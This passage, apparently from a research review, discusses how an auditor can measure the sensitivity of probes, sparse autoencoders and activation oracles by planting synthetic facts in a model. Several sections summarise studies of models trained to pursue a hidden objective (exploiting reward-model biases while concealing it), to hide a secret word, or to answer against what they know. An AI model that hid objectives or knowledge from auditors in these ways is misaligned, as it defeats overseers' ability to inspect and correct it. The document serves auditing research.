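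Planting people using varied documents could also make the host's existing knowledge about other people easier to read, because the planted people may act as celebrities. If so, the auditor's probe would work better on the host than on the original chemistry model, and she would overestimate its sensitivity on the original. She could measure this effect by planting people with a single biography each in two copies of the host and adding celebrities to only one.

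A host model that hasn't yet learned about people may also need time before it learns anything about individuals. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on varied biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. They then stopped improving for a while, at the level of an ideal model that knows nothing about any individual. They learned who was born where only after this plateau. During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the point where the model predicts an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau.

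The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people, and it was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. A chemistry model might already have suitable attention patterns from training on compounds, or it might have to develop them. If the auditor stops training during the plateau, the host may write plausible biographies without having stored anything about Tomas Verrin, her invented glassblower, in which case a probe that finds nothing about him is correct.

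### One fact in two formats

The biography experiments above started with untrained models, but the auditor plants facts in a model that is already trained. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues tested a closer case in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025). They finetuned three general-purpose models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. One version of each model was trained on all the biographies before the questions, and the other was trained on both mixed together. Both versions learned the biographies, but the mixed version scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about the remaining people.

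Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe on a model's activations as it read questions, and also applied the probe to activations recorded as the model read biographies. In the model trained in two stages, the probe found most facts when the model was reading a person's biography but missed most of them when it was reading a question about the same person. In the mixed version, the probe usually found them in both. An auditor who ran the probe on only one kind of text could therefore report that the two-stage model had the facts or that it didn't, depending on which text they chose.

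A small host may have trouble storing the same fact in several formats. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained a model with 35 million parameters on biographies of 15,000 invented people, and it recalled 83.8% of the facts. When they trained the same kind of model on both biographies and question-answer pairs, it answered nearly all the questions but recalled only 18.8% of the facts in the biography format. The two formats apparently competed for space in the model. An auditor with a small host should therefore run a behavioural check on each format she plants, because learning one may weaken recall in another.

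### How often a fact has to occur

Models trained on ordinary text also contain facts that they can recall but that a linear method can't read. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map

o ≈ Ws + b,

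where s is the activation at the subject ("Miles Davis") and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). To test a map, they used it to edit s and checked whether the model then gave another subject's answer, such as "guitar". They call the success rate causality.

Causality correlated strongly (r = 0.82) with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training text, whether early or late in training. It was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples first, but causality for this relation was only 0.44.

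These thresholds are averages over relations in three models, so the auditor shouldn't apply them to individual facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes could read nearly everything in a model that was trained on text about each person about 540 times, which is below all three thresholds. However, their test was different, and their model was trained only on biographies.

Later work also suggests that frequency explains only part of the difference. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models learned and forgot over intervals of 20,000 training steps. Models learned 8% of the facts that occurred 1 to 10 times in an interval, and forgot 5.2% of those that occurred more than 1,000 times.

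*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. It scored each linear map by how often the map reproduced the model's own answer. This score had a correlation of only 0.46 with how often the pairs appeared together, but 0.74 with how strongly the subject's name, followed only by "is known for", evoked the answer. The 0.46 figure isn't directly comparable with the result from Merullo and colleagues, who used a different score and a different kind of correlation.

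The linear maps reproduced the model's answer for 88% of countries' capitals but only 7% of people's fathers and 7% of their mothers. Rohweder and colleagues attribute the low family scores partly to the task, which has hundreds of possible answers, nearly all of them correct for only one person. Whatever the reason, a probe that finds capitals easily may miss most of what a model has stored about families, which is a concern for an auditor interested in people.

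Good recall doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a city is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe. They finetuned a model on examples like "Paris → crab", then tested whether it gave Munich the same label. Across 70 relations in each of 11 models, success on this test correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear probe could read the original relation before finetuning. The correlation was still 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for how well the model recalled the relation.

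This is somewhat reassuring for the auditor, because knowledge that her linear probe misses may also be harder for the model to build on. But a model can still recall such knowledge and may act on it. She also can't use a recall test to decide which planted facts her probe should find.

### Planting more than one form

The auditor's earlier design varied the dose but planted every fact through diverse documents, which probably lead the model to store it in the form that a probe reads most easily. Her detection rate would apply only to facts stored in that form.

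To measure the rate for other forms, she could train four more copies of the host on short texts about invented people. She would train the first on one biography per person, repeated word for word, and the second on reworded biographies with the sentences in a fixed order. The third would get biographies that are both reworded and reordered, and the fourth would get the same facts as passing remarks in chemistry papers. She needs separate copies because training on varied biographies of some people could make facts about the others easier for a probe to read.

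Each copy could have 300 people, each with one of five fears. Many people have to share a fear because a linear probe needs some of them for training and others for testing. A hundred people would appear 10 times each, another hundred 100 times each and the last hundred 1,000 times each. That makes 111,000 texts per copy, or about 8 million tokens if the texts are as short as Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

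She should choose the names and answers carefully. When Rohweder and colleagues examined what a model associated with the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was a fragment of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. A chemistry model might likewise associate a person named Bunsen with burners. Answers that begin with the same word are also a problem. Asked where people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a method judged only on the first token could score well without identifying any university.

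The auditor should report sensitivity separately for each form and each number of repetitions. If her probe found 95% of the facts from reworded and reordered biographies and 5% of those from a repeated text, an average of 50% would describe neither form. She doesn't know which form unplanted knowledge takes in the chemistry model, but her best guess is scattered remarks in papers. The rate from the fourth copy is therefore probably the most relevant to her original null result.

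## What supervised probes recover from planted facts

Slocum and colleagues ran two probing experiments on the facts they planted. One tested whether a model represents a planted falsehood as true, and the other tested whether a probe can tell planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The auditor of the chemistry model can't take her detection rate directly from either result, because she wants to know whether the model contains a kind of knowledge at all.

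### Reading a planted fact as true

A truth probe is a classifier that separates a model's activations on true statements from its activations on false ones. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 statements from DBpedia, a database that sorts real-world things into categories. Each prompt described something, such as a Colombian airline, and offered two categories. Some statements answered with the right category ("company") and others with the wrong one ("plant"). The probe used Llama 3.3 70B's layer 35 activations on the last token of the answer.

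The researchers then applied the probe to 40 multiple-choice questions about each planted fact. One question, about the equation for gravity, offered the real inverse-square law and the planted inverse-cube law. A question counted in favour of the planted fact only if the probe labelled the planted answer true and the real answer false. A probe that labelled each answer at random would do this a quarter of the time.

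Supervised probes usually favored the planted answers, except for the most egregious facts. This held both when the model had learned the facts from documents and when a system prompt merely stated them.

The results were less clear when the same claims appeared in ordinary chat. The probe favoured the planted facts only moderately, and it also often favoured them in the original model, which had never learned them. The probe may work less well on chat.

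### Telling planted facts from genuine ones

For the stricter experiment, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with 40,000 documents per fact. They also chose 20 facts that they did not plant. They trained each linear probe at layer 15 to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one.

Unlike the DBpedia probe, which was trained without planted facts, these leave-one-out probes were trained on planted falsehoods labelled as false, so they could learn any feature that planted falsehoods share. If a probe still labelled a new planted falsehood as true, the model represented that falsehood very much like genuine knowledge.

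| Class of planted fact | Does the truth probe read it as true? | Do the leave-one-out probes recognise it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Not the most egregious | Yes |
| Subtle | Usually | Yes |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | Usually | 2 of 5 facts |
| After the knowledge cutoff | Usually | No |

A probe that relied on recognising synthetic documents or recent training would mislabel the planted true facts, so those facts rule out that shortcut.

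Slocum and colleagues also trained probes without the planted true facts. These probes detected more of the five falsehoods about events before the cutoff. Two of the five still largely passed as true, as did all the falsehoods about later events. Training on synthetic documents therefore leaves a trace that a probe can use.

Planting true facts may not remove every shortcut. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see which features a similar probe relied on. As expected, features for conspiracy theories and false geographical claims counted against a statement, as did a feature for impossible scenarios, such as attaching a helium balloon to an elephant. Features for normal or cautious things counted in a statement's favour. Slocum and colleagues suspect this is because their synthetic documents often describe the planted fact as surprising. If so, the probe may have caught some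 falsehoods because of how the documents described them rather than because the model disbelieved them.

### Truth, origin and presence

Suppose the auditor has planted the fact that Tomas Verrin, her invented glassblower, is afraid of dogs. She could ask whether the host represents this claim as true, whether a probe can tell that it came from synthetic documents, or whether the host's activations contain the information at all. Only the last question bears on whether the original chemistry model lacks knowledge of people.

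One of Slocum and colleagues' models solved physics problems with the inverse-cube law, so it clearly contained the law, even if a truth probe would label the law false. The leave-one-out probes could not distinguish planted falsehoods about events after the cutoff from genuine knowledge, but that means the planting worked well. If the auditor counted either case as a failure to find knowledge, she would underestimate her probes' sensitivity.

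She could also count the wrong results as hits. A probe might detect that Tomas came from synthetic documents in both the host and the sham copy, even though the sham copy's documents give him no consistent fear. The probe would be correct about his origin, but this wouldn't show whether either model has learned what he fears.

Her original search used the stories about Anna and the flask to test whether the model represented Anna's belief. The model could represent that belief without treating any particular statement about Anna as true.

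### Turning probe readings into a sensitivity figure

A truth probe can still help measure whether a fact is present if the auditor checks how planting changes the probe's readings. She could train one on true and false chemistry statements, then apply it to "Tomas is afraid of dogs" and "Tomas is afraid of heights". If the probe favours the first statement in the host, the host may have learned the planted fact, or the probe may favour dogs over heights for any name. The original Llama had a similar bias about events after its cutoff.

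To remove this bias, she can compare the host with the sham copy. For each fact, she writes 20 pairs of statements and computes

d = (average preference for the planted answer in the host) − (average preference for it in the sham copy),

where the preference is the probe's score for the planted answer minus its score for the alternative. She also computes d for withheld facts, which neither copy has learned, and uses these to set a threshold.

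Suppose she has 100 planted facts and 100 withheld ones, and chooses a threshold that five of the withheld facts exceed. If 68 planted facts exceed it, her sensitivity is 68% at a specificity of 95%. A few of those 68 are probably luck. If 5% of facts that the probe can't read pass anyway, the share it can really read is about

(0.68 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) = 0.66.

She should count facts rather than pairs of statements, because the 20 pairs about Tomas will tend to succeed or fail together. With 100 facts, she has 100 results, not 2,000.

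Slocum and colleagues did not try to measure presence and report no figure for it. Someone could estimate it roughly from their first experiment by counting the facts that the truth probe classifies as false in the original model and as true after planting. This count would probably be too low, because a model can contain a fact without representing it as true.

### Facts that are only in the prompt

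The truth probe also classified as true most facts that were only in a system prompt, with no change to the model's weights. An earlier paper, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), may explain this. It found that truth probes respond to the sentences before a statement, sometimes including sentences that should not affect whether the statement is true.

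Context can reverse a probe's readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a ready-made conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the probe's readings had reversed on related questions, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, but had hardly changed on basic science questions. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have made the claims itself.

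Other results suggest that a prompt changes less than this. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used system prompts to make Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. When playing Darwin, the model might assert that light travels through the aether, but its truth representations changed little. The result may differ from Lampinen and colleagues' because the system prompts described a character, while their conversations contained the claims themselves.

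Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian Lens to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the activations of Qwen3-8B. These words appeared much more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. This increase did not occur in a model that had learned the same falsehood from documents. Slocum and colleagues found a similar difference with their truth probe. When a system prompt told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's readings fell more for prompted facts than for facts learned from documents.

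A truth probe therefore seems to respond both to what the model has stored and to what it has just read. When the auditor tests for Tomas's fear, she should keep every hint of it out of the prompt. She can't do that with the stories about Anna, because a story has to say who saw what. Her probe might score well by learning that Anna is usually wrong in stories containing the word "left", without finding any representation of belief.

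### When a probe finds more than the answers reveal

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for forms of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

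Most of this knowledge was also visible without a probe. Before it answers, the model gives "yes" and "no" scores, and the "yes" score minus the "no" score was usually larger for valid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.887 using this gap alone. The model always answered "yes" because the gap was positive even for invalid conclusions. Moving the cutoff raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the gap shrank to 0.008.

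The auditor's behavioural check could fail for the same reason. It compares the probabilities of two endings, so a host that always leans towards one kind of ending would fail items it had learned. She can correct for this by subtracting the sham copy's preference. She should also report sensitivity separately for planted facts that the host's output probabilities don't reveal. If a probe finds only the facts that those probabilities already reveal, she has little reason to trust it on the original model, where the outputs may reveal nothing.

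Villuri and colleagues also tested whether the probe detected invalid logic or only implausible conclusions. When they removed the premises, its overall AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal came from the conclusions alone. The drop was larger, from 0.915 to 0.592, when the invalid conclusions used the same words but swapped who did what. The auditor could likewise pair "Anna watches Ben move the flask" with "Ben watches Anna move the flask".

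In another task, the model read a list of moves on a grid and had to check where an ant ended up. For paths of four to six moves, the probe's AUC was only 0.581 and the output gap's was 0.538. For paths of two or three moves, the probe's AUC was 0.704. The shorter paths are a rough positive control because they show the probe can find this kind of answer when the model has partly worked it out.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a police technique that checks whether a suspect recognises the true detail of a crime among several decoys. The model reads a question with its possible answers, and a probe looks for the answer it recognises. Dingeto fits the probe on questions that the model is known to answer correctly, by computing

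w = average of (activation at the correct answer − mean activation at the wrong answers).

For a new question, the probe picks the answer whose activation has the largest product with w.

Dingeto told eight models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The probe recovered the hidden answer 70% to 87% of the time. For questions the models didn't know, it picked the correct answer 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. After training meant to remove a kind of knowledge from a model, the probe's accuracy on that knowledge fell to the level for unknown questions. Some of the knowledge may have survived, because a little further training can restore part of what such methods seem to remove.

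This approach could suit the auditor because she can fit w on chemistry questions, which her model can answer, and then test it on planted facts about people. If w recovers those, she has some reason to try it on unplanted facts about people, without needing to train on any. She would still have to guess which questions the original model might be able to answer. She should also measure w's accuracy on withheld facts for comparison, since accuracy on Dingeto's unknown questions was above random guessing.

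### How few positive examples a probe needs

The auditor can plant only a limited number of facts, but she has plenty of text without them. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested probes in a similar situation, with one to ten positive examples, on two tasks, detecting spam and detecting dishonest answers.

Adding many negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the best probes' AUC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positives and negatives. The benefit mostly disappeared with 50 or more positives. Larger models tended to need fewer positives.

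For spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the set this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples. But using ten or twenty times as many examples made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the synthetic text.

An auditor could therefore train a probe on a few planted items and many chemistry passages. But if a language model writes all the passages about people and chemists write all the negatives, the probe can succeed by recognising machine-written text. It would then find nothing in the original model's activations on real papers, even if that model represents people. To avoid this, she also needs machine-written negatives and some positives in the style of real chemistry papers.

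The results may also be too optimistic for her purpose. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model already answered correctly, and spam is a simple concept for a large language model. A probe could need far more examples to find a concept that a chemistry model has only partly learned.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes for evaluation awareness. Each probe is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that suggest real use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and used all 36 pairings, keeping the tasks the same.

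When Noël built two probes from the same wording but different tasks, their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. With different wordings, the similarity was 0.37. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested depended on the wording. Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores.

The test data also had a problem, because a classifier that only counted words separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC of 0.993. When Noël shuffled the labels used to build an earlier probe, the resulting meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of that probe's published scores.

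The auditor is also comparing two models, since she measures sensitivity on the host and then searches the original. If she uses only one wording, the probe might work on the host and fail on the original because the models respond to that wording differently. Noël estimates that reliable comparisons need about nine wordings, assuming that models differ as much as published scores suggest. The auditor should use at least that many, run them all on both models, and report each result. She should also run a word-counting classifier and a probe built from shuffled labels, to see how high a score she could get without finding any knowledge of people.

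Even with suitable wordings, a direction that works in the host may not work in the original model. Sturgeon and colleagues trained models to take on historical characters and compared the models' truth probes from before and after training. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 after light finetuning and 0.40 after more intensive character training. Planting facts might change the chemistry model's directions too.

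For the stories about Anna, the auditor can avoid this by training a new probe on each model, because the stories determine the right labels. The sensitivity she measures then applies to the whole procedure, including how she chooses the layer and trains the probe, so she has to follow the same steps on the original model. For facts about individual people, she can't train a new probe on the original model because she doesn't know which facts it contains. She would need a direction that she can fit in both models, such as one from chemistry questions, and evidence from the host that it also works for facts about people.

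## What searches without a fixed label recover

The auditor probed for belief, but the chemistry model may have learned something she never considered, such as that authors play down results that embarrass their own laboratory. To find that, she needs a search without a fixed label, which can fail in more ways than a probe. The tool has to turn up the knowledge, as a feature or a sentence, and then a person or another model has to recognise it. If the tool turns up 60% of the planted items and that person or model recognises half of those, the sensitivity is 30%, even if a supervised probe would find 90%.

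The reader can raise false alarms too. If she goes through 4,096 features and wrongly decides that 1% of them concern people, she will report about 41 such features in a model that has no knowledge of people. The auditor therefore has to measure both error rates for the tool and the reader together, and can't use the error rates of her probes instead.

### A game with one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. They planted knowledge with synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. In one invented bias, reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Further training then taught the model to exploit such biases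 and not to reveal its objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoder features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. Features can help connect a behaviour to its cause. If a feature is active both when the model adds chocolate to a recipe and on documents about reward models, a team has a reason to read those documents.

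Since the teams combined their tools, we can't tell from the game how often features alone would have been enough. We also can't get the sensitivity an auditor needs from the teams' success rate of three out of four, because they were all looking for the same planted objective. All four might have missed a different one. *AuditBench*, a later collection of models with various hidden behaviours, is better suited to estimating rates. The teams also had only one model to investigate, so the game didn't measure how often they would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

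The teams also had odd behaviour to start from, such as the chocolate. The auditor's chemistry model may do nothing odd at all.

### When the true features are known

In a real language model, nobody has a full list of the features that an autoencoder ought to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, got around this by generating artificial activations from 16,384 features of their own. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and an activation is the sum

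a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b,

where b is a constant offset and cᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is usually zero. About 34 features are active at a time. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Some features are much rarer than others, and some can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on 200 million of these activations, each with a dictionary of 4,096 learned features. They matched every learned feature to the true feature with the closest direction, then checked how well one predicted the other. Precision P is the share of the learned feature's activations in which the true feature was active too. Recall R is the share of the true feature's activations that the learned feature caught. The F1 score combines them:

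F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best autoencoders reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while simple probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974. Letting the autoencoders use more features at once raised recall but lowered precision, so it couldn't bring their F1 up to the probes' level.

The two scores don't cover quite the same features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes for the 4,096 most frequent true features, while the autoencoder's score is an average over the features it learned. A true feature with no matching learned feature doesn't lower that average. Even with a perfect F1, the autoencoder's 4,096 learned features could match at most a quarter of the 16,384 true features one to one. An auditor should count a planted item without a matching feature as a miss, which could put her sensitivity far below 88%.

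The dictionary was deliberately narrow, because researchers expect a language model to have more concepts than any autoencoder has room for. Rare concepts are probably the most likely to be left out of the autoencoder, since reconstructing them does little to reduce its training error. In a chemistry model processing chemistry papers, concepts about people would be rare.

The auditor could add stories about people to her autoencoder's training text. But if she adds the planted documents themselves, the autoencoder will be trained heavily on the planted items and not at all on the unplanted knowledge she wants to find. She should leave those documents out and use the same training text for the host, the sham copy and the original model.

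She also shouldn't choose an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick their active features one after another, reconstructed activations best in the benchmark but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstruction improved further and the match got worse.

These conditions favour an autoencoder because every concept is a direction, which may not be true in a language model. The benchmark also leaves out the work of interpreting features, because a program that knew the true directions did the matching. An auditor has to read the texts that activate a feature and work out what they have in common.

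### Translators that answer from their own knowledge

Some newer tools use another language model to describe activations in words. These descriptions are easier to interpret, but they may reflect the describing model's own knowledge instead of what the activations contain.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first checked whether existing tests could show that a translator reads anything from activations beyond the text that produced them. One translator was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B finetuned to answer questions about activations. It averaged 64% correct over six sets of questions, such as which currency a country uses. An ordinary copy of Llama that received the original text and no activations also got 64%. A good score on those questions is therefore no evidence that a translator reads anything more than the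 text.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a dataset of 72 made-up people with six attributes each: a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In one version, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with the person's name. Another shuffles the attributes between people, and a third uses invented names and attributes. For each version, they trained a host on about 36,000 biographies and interviews, recorded its activations on a sentence that contained only a person's name, and asked the translator about that person.

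| Version | Example | Countries the translator named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 72% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 3% |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | 0% |

The host had learned the invented facts. It recalled 86% of the countries and between 50% and 92% of the facts for each kind of attribute. The translator scored zero on countries and on the other five attributes, so it missed facts the host had learned. An auditor who tested only the correlated version would have believed that the translator found 72% of planted countries.

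When the translator read activations from the shuffled host, it gave the country from the correlated version 94% of the time. For example, it would output Pakistan for a man the host had learned was French. Apparently it recovered the name from the activations and guessed the rest.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, which matters more for false alarms. They taught the translator about invented people, then gave it activations from a host that had never read about them. The translator still named the value it had been taught between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers were lucky guesses, but luck probably doesn't explain the higher scores. An auditor who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that the host knew these people.

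It is hard to choose a translator for a domain-restricted model. A copy of the chemistry model may lack the words to describe a belief, and finetuning it to answer questions in English would also teach it about people. A general-purpose model has the words, but it could guess answers from what it learned about people in training. It may also be unable to read the chemistry model's activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral, a model from a different family, to translate Llama's activations, its accuracy on the six sets of questions ranged from 0% to 20%, compared with 41% to 84% for the Llama translator. They suggest that more training might help.

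### Activation Oracles on planted people

Activation Oracles, which Donnelly and colleagues tried on evaluation awareness, are translators with broader training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and most required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations it received. None of the activations came from a finetuned model, so the training included no examples of finding planted knowledge.

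Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. On open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?", oracles for three open-weight models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies of the models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

The host models answered over 80% of the open questions correctly, but only about 55% of the yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing would give 50%. The result of the behavioural check therefore depends on the type of question. Open questions would lead the auditor to conclude that most of the planting worked and the oracle missed most of what was there, but with yes-or-no questions the planting seems to have failed, and she might blame that for the oracle's misses. She should run and report both, as with the different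 text formats that Zhang and colleagues tested. For two of the model families, the oracles did better on the yes-or-no questions than the hosts did, so a host that fails such a check may still contain the fact.

It is hard to say how high an oracle could have scored, because often only three to five people shared an attribute, too few to train a linear probe for comparison. In a related dataset with enough people, Li and colleagues' probes averaged only 25%.

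The same kind of oracle did very differently on other planted items, so sensitivity measured on one kind of knowledge is a poor guide to sensitivity on another. With a model trained to hide what it had learned about the user's gender, the oracle was right 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle found the word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier tool for reading activations had found it just 4% of the time.

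### What a list of answers is worth

The secret-word game also shows how much an auditor loses by not knowing what she is looking for. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on 20 hidden words. In one condition, the oracle wrote its answer freely. In the other, the researchers scored each of the 20 words and took the most probable one as the answer.

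| Model | Correct in free text | Correct with the 20 words listed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Guessing from the list would give 5%, so guessing doesn't explain most of the gain. In free text, the wrong answers were mostly generic words, such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right one. The list excludes those words. But an auditor can write such a list only for knowledge she planted. If she measures her sensitivity with the list and then searches the original model without it, she will overestimate how much that search can find.

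She could make the same mistake when choosing a layer. Torrielli and colleagues picked the layer for three of their oracles by checking which gave the most correct answers, which nobody can do for unplanted knowledge. The choice made a large difference for Qwen3.6-27B, where 41% of answers were correct at three quarters of the model's depth and only 6% at half.

Accuracy also varied about tenfold across secret words. Each oracle answered 6,000 questions about only 20 words, so a different 20 might have given quite a different average.

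An oracle usually produces an answer whether or not it has found anything. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) report that answers are often too vague to prove wrong and oracles confidently make things up when pushed to be specific. Asking for a confidence rating doesn't help. In the tests by Torrielli and colleagues, the Gemma-2-9B oracle rated its confidence 100 out of 100 almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave its wrong answers higher confidence ratings on average than its right ones.

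Asking the same question repeatedly works better. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, sampled ten answers per item in the secret-word game and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. The answers they kept were right 94.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% without the filter. However, only 19.4% of the items passed. The share of all items with a correct answer that survived was

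0.194 × 0.943 = 0.18,

so the filter removed more than half of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones. This is a good trade for an auditor who wants to trust what an oracle reports. For one who wants to interpret its silence, it makes things worse, because a silent oracle now means less.

Thresholds can also hide knowledge in yes-or-no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one task, detecting whether a model was flattering its user, accuracy was 0.50, which is chance, so an auditor who read only the answers would record a null result. But the AUC, computed from how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", was 0.83.

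### Oracles that learn not to see

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the host's own activations, the obvious remedy when it misses planted knowledge, can make it worse at finding that knowledge. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game, each with one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Then they trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same questions every time, and tested every oracle on every copy.

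In the copies that gave helpful hints and had trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same word only 35%. Their misses depended on the word rather than on the copy they were reading. When a new copy had learned both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" copy could still find "moon" but mostly missed "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

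A linear probe could still read the secret word from the oracle's own activations, even when the oracle didn't output it. Undoing the finetuning in the oracle's layers 18 to 23 did most to restore the word's probability. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was in the background of every training example and never helped to answer the question.

The study covers five words in one model, and the effect was smaller in copies trained to refuse all requests for the secret. But the effect creates a problem for tests that use planted knowledge. Suppose the auditor trains an oracle on the original chemistry model and uses it on the host. The oracle can't have learned to ignore the planted facts, because they were absent during its training. Any unplanted knowledge of people was present throughout. If that knowledge was active often enough, the oracle might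 find the planted facts easily but miss the knowledge the auditor cares about. Nobody seems to have tested this. The effect may turn out to be small, because scattered knowledge about people is probably much less constant than a secret word in a model that does little but play the game.

### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for training questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model V to describe an activation h in a few paragraphs, and another model R to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

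‖h − R(V(h))‖².

If a description leaves out something important, the activation should be harder to rebuild from it. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to automated auditing agents and had them investigate the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden objective. These agents identified the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools. They could also succeed without the training data, which earlier work had relied on. The test is therefore closer to the auditor's situation, though it still covers only one planted objective.

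The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details. They also found that claims recurring over several neighbouring words were more reliable than isolated ones. So a description that mentions a jealous chemist may be decent evidence that the model is representing rivalry, but poor evidence about who is jealous.

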